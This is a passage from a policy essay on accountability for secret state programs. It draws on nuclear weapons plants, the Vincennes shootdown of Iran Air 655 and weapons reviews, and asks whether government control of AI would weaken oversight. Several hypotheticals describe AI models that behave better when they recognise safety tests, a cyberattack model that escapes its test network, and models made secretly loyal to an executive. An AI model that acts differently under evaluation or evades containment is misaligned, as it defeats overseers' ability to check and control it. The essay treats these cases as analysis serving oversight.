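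Unlike people downwind of the tests, people living near the plants could sue the companies that ran the plants. A jury awarded two of the first six Hanford plaintiffs a total of about $500,000 in 2005. In 2016, Dow and Rockwell, which had taken over Rocky Flats from Dow in 1975, settled with nearby property owners for $375 million. The Energy Department had indemnified the companies, so taxpayers bore the cost. Each set of lawsuits took about 25 years.

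### The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act

In 1990 Congress apologized to people harmed by the tests and by uranium mining, and created a program to compensate them. Someone who had lived in a listed area during the tests and later developed a listed cancer could receive $50,000 without proving that fallout had caused it. Uranium miners could receive $100,000. The program avoided the hardest question in the lawsuits, but it also paid some people who would have become ill anyway and excluded others who had lived just outside the listed areas.

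Congress widened the program in 2000, let it lapse in June 2024 and revived it in July 2025. The payment for people who lived downwind of the tests is now $100,000. *Radiation Exposure Screening and Education Program (RESEP)*, a health center's guide, explains that the new law also covers residents of parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Alaska and Kentucky affected by waste from the wartime bomb project, and that claimants have until the end of 2027 to file. New Mexico's uranium miners had been eligible since 1990, but the 2025 law was the first to cover downwind residents there, 80 years after the state's first atomic test.

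The Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 02/26/2026* (2026) lists about $1.37 billion paid to more than 27,000 people downwind under the old rules. By late February 2026, the department had approved 1,946 claims of all kinds under the new rules and had about 12,000 pending. Senator Hawley's office later put payments under the new law at more than $320 million. In a summary of a bill to expand the program, Representative Moylan's office (2026) says the current program still leaves out some exposed communities and offers little help with the long-term cost of care.

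### The raid on Rocky Flats

Outside checks on the weapons plants began to work in the 1980s. In 1984 environmental groups persuaded a federal judge that hazardous waste law applied to a weapons plant in Tennessee, although the Energy Department had denied this. Journalists, workers and neighbors also drew attention to contamination at other sites.

On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency searched Rocky Flats for evidence of illegal waste disposal. They got past the plant's armed guards by arranging a meeting with managers about a supposed terrorist threat. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 to ten environmental crimes and paid an $18.5 million fine. The plant stopped making weapon cores in 1989 and never resumed.

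The raid was possible because one part of the government was willing to investigate another, and because Congress had made some of the conduct a crime. Members of the grand jury wanted to indict individuals, including Energy Department employees, but prosecutors charged only the company.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that sovereign immunity protected the Department of Energy from state fines for past violations of the hazardous waste law. Congress waived that immunity within months. It could similarly allow fines or lawsuits against a government AI laboratory.

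### The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board

In 1988 Congress created a permanent watchdog for the weapons plants, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It is meant to have five expert members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Its staff have security clearances, and some work full time at the plants. The law entitles the board to "prompt and unfettered access" to the facilities, people and information it considers necessary. The board can make public recommendations, which the energy secretary must answer publicly, but it cannot fine the Energy Department or close a plant.

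The board was useful early on. In 1990 it pressed the department to deal with Hanford waste tanks containing chemicals that could explode if they overheated. The department generally cooperated for most of the board's history, though it rejected a 2019 recommendation about radioactive tritium at its Savannah River site in South Carolina. An earlier department order had sharply limited the board's access to contractors, according to Defense Daily. Congress responded by having the two agencies negotiate an access agreement, which they completed in 2022.

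That agreement is not working well. In July 2025 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2025) told Congress that the department had not denied it any information in the previous six months. A year later, the Board (2026) reported eight explicit denials and called its access problems "the most significant in its history". It could not finish a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. Faulty testers could send stray current into a weapon.

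Officials said this was because some meetings mostly concerned buildings outside the board's authority, and some documents were for internal use or concerned decisions the department had not yet made. An agency does need to discuss ideas privately, and the board is not entitled to inspect every building. But the withheld documents include technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from nuclear safety rules at Pantex. The law also lets the board judge what it needs to see, and under the department's reasoning, the board would often see documents only after a decision was final.

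The board has only one member left, so it lacks the quorum to issue formal recommendations, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaign article. President Trump had announced no nominees when ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* appeared in summer 2026. The White House requested $45 million for the board for 2027, up from $42 million, so money is not the main problem.

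The board had also stopped posting its inspectors' weekly reports while it and the department discussed what was too sensitive to publish. Some information still becomes public. In October, *WIPP experienced two ‘near misses’ in August, DNFSB says* (ExchangeMonitor, 2026) described a staff report on two narrowly avoided accidents at a nuclear waste site. But in late November, *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported that the board still lacked full access to the Nevada site.

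These restrictions have come as the government tries to build weapons faster. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) argues that the Energy Department is returning to its Cold War habits while weakening its safety rules. Another letter from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2026) reports that some contractors continued significant weapons work with little day-to-day federal supervision during a lapse in government funding.

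### The Navy's reactors

Secret government programs can be safe. The US Navy has operated reactors on submarines and ships for more than 7,000 reactor-years since the 1950s, and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. It lost two nuclear submarines, Thresher in 1963 and Scorpion in 1968. Investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss, although a reactor shutdown may have left Thresher without the power to surface.

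Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the Navy's reactor program for more than three decades, and each director now normally serves eight years. The director is responsible for the reactors from design to disposal, so it is hard to leave a hidden fault for someone else. An accident would endanger the Navy's own crews, who live close to the reactors, whereas Hanford endangered farmers downwind. The Navy could also lose an expensive ship and access to foreign ports.

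Congress excluded the naval program from the safety board's authority, but civilian reactor experts have reviewed its designs, and Congress's auditors judged its safety practices adequate in 1991. The public still has to rely largely on the Navy's own account, though a major accident in a harbor would be hard to hide.

The Soviet navy's reactors were also secret and state-run, but their safety record was much worse than the American program's. Eight sailors died within weeks of a cooling failure on the submarine K-19 in 1961, and an explosion during refueling killed ten people near Vladivostok in 1985. Secrecy alone therefore cannot explain the difference. The American program had better engineering and management, but people outside a secret program may not find out whether it is well engineered and managed until something goes wrong.

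### Private companies that hid problems

Private ownership did not prevent concealment either. General Electric, DuPont, Dow and Rockwell kept the weapons program's secrets because the government, their customer, required it.

Commercial operators have also hidden problems without a military reason. Tokyo Electric Power Company falsified safety records at its nuclear plants for years, partly to conceal cracks. An engineer who had inspected the equipment for General Electric told Japanese regulators in 2000, and they gave the company his name. After the regulators published the findings in 2002, senior executives resigned and the company temporarily shut down all 17 of its reactors for inspection. The regulators acted slowly and badly, but once the facts were public they had the power to keep reactors closed, which nobody outside the weapons program could do at Hanford in 1949.

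### Similarities to AI programs

A military agency that trained its own AI models could easily have the AEC's conflict of interest. The same officials might set a deadline for a new cyberattack model, decide whether its test network was safe, and classify the records if the model escaped. As in *Allen*, general instructions to be careful would probably not help a victim sue.

Lessons could also fail to spread between agencies. If one agency discovered that its models recognized safety tests and behaved better during them, another might not hear of it before using a similar model. Agencies could learn some of these lessons from companies, which build comparable models and have disclosed some of their accidents. The Cold War weapons complexes had no similar source, since no commercial plant made plutonium for bombs and published its mistakes. But company disclosures may miss problems in a government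 model, which may have capabilities or training that no company's model shares.

Radiation was easier for outsiders to trace than harm from AI would be. Martell could find plutonium in Colorado soil without the AEC's permission, and Medvedev could learn about Mayak from papers on contaminated wildlife. A cyberattack leaves evidence on the victim's computers that may not identify the attacker, and bad military or intelligence advice from an AI might cause harm that leaves nothing for an outsider to examine. The weapons plants also had neighbors who could organize and state governments that could regulate their air and water, while the victims of an AI accident may live in different countries and not know of one another.

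A compensation law like the 1990 law would help people whose losses were hard to trace. Congress could pay any business damaged by a particular piece of government software without asking who was careless, but the government would first have to admit that the software was its own.

Delays in disclosing accidents would matter more for AI. Hanford's tanks were still in use when the Soviet Union admitted the Mayak explosion, so the warning was useful even after 32 years. AI laboratories replace their models quickly, so a report on how one failed could come too late to help with the next several versions. A cleared inspector working inside the laboratory could respond faster, provided officials could not cut off their access.

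Only some of the Navy's methods would transfer to AI. The government could give one director long-term responsibility for a model and everything trained from it. But AI models change faster than naval reactors, and engineers understand them less well. The staff of an AI laboratory also would not necessarily be among the people its model harmed.

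## Iran Air Flight 655, weapons reviews and state responsibility

Many of the people a military AI system could harm live abroad, where the Federal Tort Claims Act does not help them. Their own government may still have a claim against the state that harmed them, under rules of international law that bind states but not companies. A treaty also requires most states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. The best test of the rules on claims between states is a 1988 case in which an American warship with an advanced computer system shot down an Iranian airliner.

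### The crew and the computer

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, where the US Navy was protecting oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War. Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military planes shared. The crew of the Vincennes mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter and, about seven minutes after takeoff, fired two missiles at it, killing all 290 people on board.

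The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links radar, computers and missiles and can track many aircraft at once. Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft, which was the crew's job. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the ship's data tapes showed the airliner above 12,000 feet and still climbing, at about 380 knots, when Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. His crew had told him the plane was descending and speeding up. The ship's report afterward put the plane at 7,800 feet and 445 knots.

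The error began when a sailor left the equipment that reads aircraft identification signals aimed at the airport for about 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. It probably picked up a military code from a plane on the ground, which he matched to the Airbus. Navy medical experts thought that another sailor, under stress, then unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed, which they called "scenario fulfillment". An officer called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. The officer advising Rogers on air defense could have checked the altitude on his own console, but he passed on what he had heard.

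The system's design may be partly at fault. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended that designers consider adding this. The airliner's track number had also changed, and a British ship briefly reused the old number for a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away. An operator on the Vincennes called up data on that aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots, and some of the wrong figures may have come from there.

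The investigating officer, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. But crews should not simply trust the computer, because it can also be wrong. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British jet and an American one as missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen.

### The Navy's inquiry

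The inquiry was fast. Fogarty reported on July 28, and the defense secretary approved the findings on August 19, less than seven weeks after the shooting. The published report also included the evidence that the crew had been wrong, while the Air Force gave the widows of the B-29 crash much less information.

But Fogarty served on the staff of Central Command, which was responsible for American forces in the Gulf, and its commander had appointed him. He found no negligence or culpable conduct by anyone in the Navy and thought Iran shared the responsibility. Crowe argued that Iran bore most of it because it had let an airliner fly into a gunfight. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, although it faulted one officer for not properly verifying what he told Rogers. The Navy later gave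 Rogers a medal for his time in command.

Fogarty was probably right that Rogers believed his ship was in danger. An investigator from outside the military might have been more willing to ask whether an adequately trained crew would have made so many errors, and whether the ship should have been there.

### Koohi v. United States

Relatives of some of the dead sued in California, accusing the United States of operating the *Vincennes* negligently and the makers of Aegis of designing it badly. The Ninth Circuit appeals court barred both claims in *Koohi v. United States* (1992).

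Judge Stephen Reinhardt rejected the government's argument that judges should not examine a military operation at all, pointing out that in 1900 the Supreme Court had ruled against the Navy's wartime seizure of two Spanish fishing boats. The obstacle to the suit was the combatant activities exception, which applies only in wartime. Congress had not declared war on Iran, but Reinhardt held that it was enough that the executive had deliberately entered an organized series of significant battles with another country's forces. On his reading, the exception applies even if the military acts carelessly or shoots down a civilian plane on purpose.

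Reinhardt gave three reasons why Congress would have wanted this. Fear of lawsuits might make people in combat too cautious. War harms countless innocent people, so it would be odd to compensate only the few whom American negligence had injured. And few Americans would want to punish their own troops for acts of self-defense.

These reasons are weaker for the manufacturers. An engineer who designs a display years before a battle has time to be careful, and careful design would not make a captain hesitate. The court reasoned instead that neither the military nor its suppliers owe a duty of care to people the military directs force against. Under that reasoning, nobody owed the passengers a legal duty. The Supreme Court's *Hencely* decision has since narrowed contractors' protection to what the military ordered or authorized.

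Congress could remove the obstacle because it was a statute, not a limit on the courts' powers. Unless it did, the passengers' families had to depend on Iran.

### How one state makes a claim against another

Under the rules of state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state owes reparation for its wrongful acts. Most of these rules are customary law, which binds states without a treaty. A claim for reparation has to pass several tests.

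The first is attribution, which means that the conduct has to be the state's own. This is easy to show for a navy crew, even one that disobeys orders. A private firm's conduct counts if the firm was acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A company testing a model for the market would not normally meet this condition, but one running a military operation under contract might. A state could not avoid attribution by arguing that its AI model did something unexpected, because its own forces chose to use the model.

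The claimant must then show that the state breached an international obligation. A state can breach some obligations without meaning to. The law of armed conflict forbids attacks directed at civilians and requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets. Lawyers disagree about when an honest mistake breaks these rules.

Peacetime cyber accidents are harder still. Suppose the escaped government model wiped servers in Rotterdam. The Netherlands holds that a cyber operation can violate its sovereignty even if it falls short of a use of force. Britain has denied that any such separate rule exists. If Britain is right, the Dutch government might have no breach to complain of.

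Reparation can mean restoring what was lost, paying compensation, or giving what lawyers call satisfaction, such as an apology. The claim belongs to the state, which can decline to bring it or trade it away in a wider deal. These rules would not help an American freight company against its own government.

Finally, the claimant needs a forum, and many claims fail for lack of one. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case only if both states have consented. In 1985 the United States announced that it was withdrawing its general consent, so a state suing it now has to find a treaty in which the United States agreed to let the court settle disputes.

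### Iran's case and the 1996 settlement

Iran first complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel. Iran was unhappy with the response, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016), and went to the International Court of Justice in May 1989. According to the court's summary, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, Iran relied on two aviation treaties, and the United States objected that the court had no jurisdiction. The judges were due to hear that objection in September 1994, but the two governments asked for a postponement to negotiate.

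Iran and the United States settled in February 1996, more than seven years after the shootdown. The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* provided $61.8 million for the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. It recorded that the United States had expressed "deep regret" but contained no admission of fault, and the parties agreed that it would not be a legal precedent.

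News accounts sometimes give the larger sum of $131.8 million. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award on Agreed Terms* (1996) shows that the other $70 million settled banking disputes unrelated to the airliner, and that some of it came from accounts already holding disputed funds. The tribunal's three Iranian members added a note saying that most of the total was evidently for the ICJ case. They may have wanted the payment for the airliner to look bigger, or the governments may have divided the money to suit them both.

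The ICJ case achieved more than the California lawsuit. The families received money, and American lawyers acknowledged in their ICJ briefs that the Vincennes had been in Iranian waters, as the Ninth Circuit noted. But no judge decided whether the United States had broken the law.

Iran did get a ruling on another part of the same conflict. In 2003 the ICJ found that American attacks on Iranian oil platforms were not justified as measures to protect essential security interests, but it awarded Iran nothing because the attacks had not breached the commercial treaty that gave the court jurisdiction. The United States announced in 2018 that it was ending that treaty, so Iran could not use it to sue over the 2026 war.

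### Reviewing weapons before use

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, covers weapons before they are used. A state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The state might examine whether the weapon can be aimed at a military target, or whether it causes unnecessary suffering.

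More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia, but the United States, Israel, India and Iran have not. The Pentagon has still required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and each military service has its own lawyers and procedures. Most estimates of the number of states known to run regular reviews are around 20 or fewer. Others may review weapons in secret or rely on the country that sold them the weapon.

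Article 36 does not require a state to disclose its weapons reviews. No international body inspects them, and the lawyers who conduct them work for the ministry that wants the weapon. Secrecy is reasonable because a review may describe a weapon's weaknesses, but it also prevents outsiders from knowing whether the review was careful or a formality.

### Systems that change after the review

A legal review works best for a weapon that behaves the same way over time, such as a rifle bullet. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that current certification procedures offer little guidance for AI. In one of their examples, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They also warn that models advising commanders can drift, becoming less reliable over time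 without operators noticing.

If a developer updates a model every month and a review takes three months, the military must either use an old version or use one its lawyers have not examined. It could have lawyers review only major changes, but a small amount of extra training can alter a model's behavior in ways nobody intended.

Drift is harder to deal with because the model may not change. If an enemy starts disguising its trucks, for instance, a model that was accurate in the spring may make many more mistakes by autumn. Nothing prompts a new review unless someone is measuring the errors. Lawyers could approve a model only for certain places and targets, and require the military to stop using it if its error rate passed a limit. In combat, however, it may take weeks to learn who was in a building, if anyone finds out.

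### When a general-purpose model counts as a weapon

Article 36 covers the means and methods of warfare as well as weapons. "Means" include the systems that guide and support weapons, and "methods" are the ways forces use them. The article plainly covers a model that chooses a target and steers a drone to it, and almost certainly does not cover one that drafts supply orders. A model that sorts through intelligence and recommends targets for an officer to approve falls between these cases.

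The argument against reviewing such a model is that an officer still decides, and armies do not submit every map or spreadsheet to legal review. The argument for reviewing it is that the officer may have little time and no independent way to check the list. The captain of the Vincennes also made the decision himself, but he relied on what others had told him.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose judging a system by what it does. They would require extra oversight for systems that help decide on or advise about the use of lethal force, if AI is necessary for the system to work and creates risks particular to AI. This would include the model that recommends targets. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues for treating the software that links the finding of a target to the strike as a weapon system. These proposals are sensible, but the boundary would still be difficult to draw, because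 the same general-purpose model might summarize a budget and then an intelligence report, and the second summary could lead to a strike.

The wording of the weapons-review rule is even further from covering AI research. A model that helps engineers build more capable models is not a weapon, means or method of warfare, however dangerous the result might be.

The cyberattack model that wiped the freight company's servers would probably count, because its purpose is to damage an enemy's systems, and the Air Force has required legal reviews of cyber capabilities since 2011. But the lawyers would ask whether the military could lawfully use the model in war. They would not necessarily ask whether the laboratory had sealed its test network, and its failure to do so caused the accident.

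### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. The current public version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before the military fields them, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. If machine learning changes how a system operates, staff must test it again. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, even autonomous ones, so it would not have applied to the freight company's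 accident.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to help them, but no major new limits. A weapon's classification matters because semi-autonomous weapons generally do not need the senior review. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons could already operate fully autonomously but count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine and policy restrict how troops use them. Changing those restrictions can be much quicker than changing hardware.

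The public learns little about how the reviews go. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that the Pentagon would not discuss its reviews of particular weapons nine months after the revision. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of approvals and waivers, so at least some people outside the department should learn of them, although they may not be free to disclose them.

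On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Democratic Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid update could endanger American troops and allies, and asked what would protect them if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The next month, a Senate committee approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has finished the update, which was due in early September.

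An annual review could be useful because AI changes so fast, but it also gives an administration in a hurry a regular chance to loosen the rules. This helps explain why Anthropic wanted its limit on autonomous weapons in a contract, which the Pentagon could not rewrite alone.

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to speed up the use of drones and robots. It is supposed to begin operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The memo sets milestones for matters such as careers, purchasing powers and a commander. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the legislation sought for the project.

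### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The 2026 war with Iran raised the question of what an inquiry into AI-assisted targeting would look like. American forces reportedly used Anthropic's models in their targeting, but nobody has shown that the models played a part in the airstrike that killed 120 schoolchildren. A model might have proposed the site, summarized a report about it, or had nothing to do with the strike. No inquiry appears to have published findings on the models' role.

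Bechrakis, in *Code of War*, argues that AI systems that suggest targets make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible, because they shape the options an officer considers before anyone decides to attack. State responsibility does not raise quite the same problem, since the strike is the state's act regardless of who or what suggested the target. But another government would still need evidence of how the attackers had verified the target.

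The Vincennes had recorded its radar data, so Fogarty could show that the crew was wrong. But the tapes did not preserve the displays of Rogers and two of his senior officers, so nobody could establish exactly what information they had called up. An inquiry into an AI-assisted strike would need equivalent records of which version of the model was running, what data it received, what it recommended and how long the officer spent checking. If the military does not save these, even an honest investigator may be unable to tell whether the model's recommendation or the officer's decision was at fault.

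### Whether these duties affect design

Robinson's *AI Defense Contracts and the Legal Limits of Autonomous Weapons* describes the present rules on military AI as fragmented and largely nonbinding. The strongest evidence for this view is how few consequences anyone aboard the Vincennes faced after the ship shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing everyone on the plane. Victims cannot enforce a weapons review, and a state that conducts a careless one will probably never have to explain it.

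Defenders of the reviews can reply that victims' remedies come too late, while a lawyer who objects to a design on paper can have it changed cheaply. Legal rules have sometimes stopped a weapon before troops used it. In 1995 the US Army cancelled a rifle-mounted laser as governments were agreeing to ban lasers designed to blind people. Engineers can also design weapons to meet some of the directive's requirements, such as limits on where a weapon operates and a way to stop it. Flight 655 also led the Navy to fund years of research into how crews make decisions under stress and how displays could help them, even though the Navy had not lost in court.

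The laser ban was specific, though, and other governments and campaigners were watching, whereas "appropriate levels of human judgment" is vague enough for a determined official to approve almost anything. The reviews are therefore likely to catch designs that are clearly unlawful or that commanders fear might fire on their own troops. They offer strangers much less protection from a weapon that is lawful on paper but unreliable, because the people deciding how much unreliability to accept do not risk being killed by it.

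## Arguments over whether state control would reduce accountability

No government is publicly known to have built a leading AI model itself, so arguments about whether a state project would be more accountable than a company are partly guesswork. Many of the people making these arguments are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at almost every mental task, or superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any person. They therefore assume higher stakes than in any AI accident so far.

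### One project in place of several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western companies' AGI work into a single project would probably do harm, because it would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise to recognize wrongdoing and a reason to expose it, and a single project would have no rivals. It would also work more closely with the government, leaving fewer independent centers of power.

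Lawmakers could limit the project's powers or make it share its models with companies that sell access to them. But Hadshar and Davidson point out that a government could later drop these rules, while a company with competitors has to keep offering good products to survive.

The 2026 break-ins give their argument some support. Anthropic searched its own test records because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and a single project would have had no competitor's disclosure to prompt a search. But competition also helped the Pentagon reject Anthropic's two limits.

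Hadshar and Davidson call the overall effect very unclear. They might be wrong, for instance, if the government could protect one project from spies but not several, or if regulators could not stop companies from racing. Private control has dangers too. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a chief executive could have AI workers make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the executive. Those models could pass the loyalty to later ones, some of which might end up in the armed forces.

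A state that relied heavily on AI could also lose an internal check. Officials and soldiers sometimes refuse or delay unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that nobody may be left to refuse once AI systems do these jobs. The suppliers could not easily report misuse either, because government contracts often forbid them to keep records of how officials use their models.

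### Elected governments and unelected executives

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, perhaps through contracts that joined the leading companies. He expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and thinks elected governments should control such weapons. He argues that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which tried and failed to remove Sam Altman.

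During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons maker Anduril, asked who would decide what counts as "autonomous" or "defensive" in a post quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Someone has to interpret any limit on military AI, and Luckey wants that to be someone voters can remove. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, argues that no government will tolerate a company whose technology rivals its army. Even if he is right, that is no reason to expect the government to use the technology well. Thompson himself wants new laws and stronger oversight.

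The podcast host Robert Wiblin replies that people can judge a process by its results as well as by who runs it. Someone can believe that elected officials should decide how to use AI and still object if those officials choose mass surveillance. *Liberty by Design* recommends designing institutions on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant. Aschenbrenner's argument also relies on generals to refuse illegal orders, but AI might replace those generals.

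*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) accepts that traditional checks were not designed for superintelligence. It calls for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no one person or group could use the technology unchecked. But the American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent, so that chain of command is a poor model for restraining a president.

### How Congress, inspectors general and auditors oversee secret programs

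Voters cannot punish officials for something they never hear about. When a program is secret, voters depend on the few outsiders who are allowed to examine it.

Members of the congressional intelligence and defense committees can question officials in closed hearings, deny a program funding, and write conditions into the annual defense and intelligence bills. But the president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight congressional leaders, and members generally cannot tell voters what they learn.

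Besides taking complaints from staff, inspectors general can demand an agency's records. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year and that the public gets an unclassified version. The defense secretary can stop some of the inspector general's investigations on national security grounds, but must tell Congress. Presidents can also replace inspectors general. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once, including the Pentagon's. A judge ruled that September that he had broken the law, but did not reinstate them.

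The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits programs for Congress and can examine much classified work, but it cannot sue for records of activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Hastings-Woodhouse also doubts that either the GAO or an ordinary inspector general has the technical skill to test an AGI project's safety claims.

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks describes a "double black box" in which secrecy hides what officials decided, and even the officials may not know why an AI system recommended it. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book, adds that legislators may not know which incidents to investigate if nobody tells them that AI was involved. Many in both parties also see AI as the key to winning a new cold war with China,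 so they may want little oversight.

The National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records shows how this oversight can fail. For years the agency gathered records of millions of people's calls. A secret court approved this, and the intelligence committees knew about it. Senator Ron Wyden hinted that the government was reading the law in a way that would shock the public, but he could not say how. At a public hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew the answer was wrong but could not correct it in public. The public found out about the program that June because Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked a court order. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law had never authorized the program.

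Congress then ended the bulk collection and required officials to consider releasing the secret court's most important opinions. Patel considers this a real gain because the public has since learned how several surveillance programs work and whether agencies follow the rules. An opinion released in 2023 showed that FBI staff had improperly searched a database of intercepted communications more than 278,000 times. The FBI had tightened its procedures by then. Its searches for Americans' information fell from almost three million in 2021 to about 120,000 in 2022, although a single hacking investigation had inflated the 2021 figure.

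This success would be hard to repeat for AI development. The surveillance court had supervised the searches and written opinions that officials could later release, but no court supervises how a classified laboratory trains and tests its models.

### Control through contracts and orders

Many analysts doubt that Washington will take over the AI companies outright. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) expects American control to grow in stages while the companies stay private, with formal takeover as a last resort. Each stage would affect different checks:

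| Stage | What changes | Checks that weaken | Checks that remain or grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Developers report tests and accidents to officials | Few, though officials may classify some of what they learn | Officials know more, and private checks continue |
| Conditional permission | Officials influence who may use a model and when | Customers and independent researchers may lose access | Injury suits, insurers and investors |
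| Operational integration | Developers do classified work for the government | Staff cannot speak freely, and plaintiffs, insurers and investors cannot see the records | Inspectors general gain a role, and commercial products face the usual checks |
| Formal takeover | The government owns the developer | Private investors leave, and government immunities replace ordinary injury law | Freedom of information law now covers the developer |

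Most of the damage to private checks would come as AI companies' operations were integrated with the government's, before anyone called it nationalization. Congress would probably have to vote on buying OpenAI, but agencies can sign classified contracts without a separate vote on each one.

The government has already influenced the release of a model without a settled procedure for doing so. In mid-2026 it temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 over a reported way around the model's safeguards, apparently after Amazon's cloud business alerted officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited. If officials were right, they may have prevented real harm, but the government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders had no way to check. The Cairo Review treats who had authority to decide as more important than the flaw itself.

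*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues, against Aschenbrenner, that the government can protect military uses of AI without controlling the whole industry. Much of the supply chain for bombers and submarines is private and open. This limited approach would keep most checks on commercial AI but do little for people harmed by the military versions. A crisis could also end it. The Cairo Review lists a Chinese breakthrough and heavy military dependence on AI among the events that could push Washington toward more control.

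In China, private ownership is a weaker sign of independence. Officials can steer a company through licensing, access to computing power and partnerships with state-owned firms, so they have less need to seize it. They also have a reason not to seize it, because the best researchers might leave a company run by bureaucrats.

### Punishing failures and preventing them

The debate often merges the question of whether anyone can punish a developer after its AI causes harm with the question of whether the prospect of punishment makes the developer less likely to build or use a dangerous system. State control clearly weakens many of the ways to punish developers for harm, but its effect on prevention is harder to predict.

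Suppose a three-month delay for safety work would cost a company $2 billion in sales and cut the chance of a terrible accident from 2% to 1%. If the company could pay at most $10 billion in damages, the delay would save it only $100 million in expected damages, so it would not delay. But if the accident would do $1 trillion of harm, the delay would prevent $10 billion of expected harm and be well worth it for society. A government that had no sales to lose and cared about all the victims might wait, even if no court could punish it.

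The best argument for expecting a state to be more careful is Hastings-Woodhouse's point that a single government project could set one list of danger signs that require a pause, without fear that a less careful company would overtake it. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy in 2025 allowed it to relax its safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. "Plan B" in AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* would have the government build a lead of at least a year and then use it to make AI safe. The plan includes sabotaging projects that refuse to cooperate, such as Chinese ones, and that sabotage could start a conflict.

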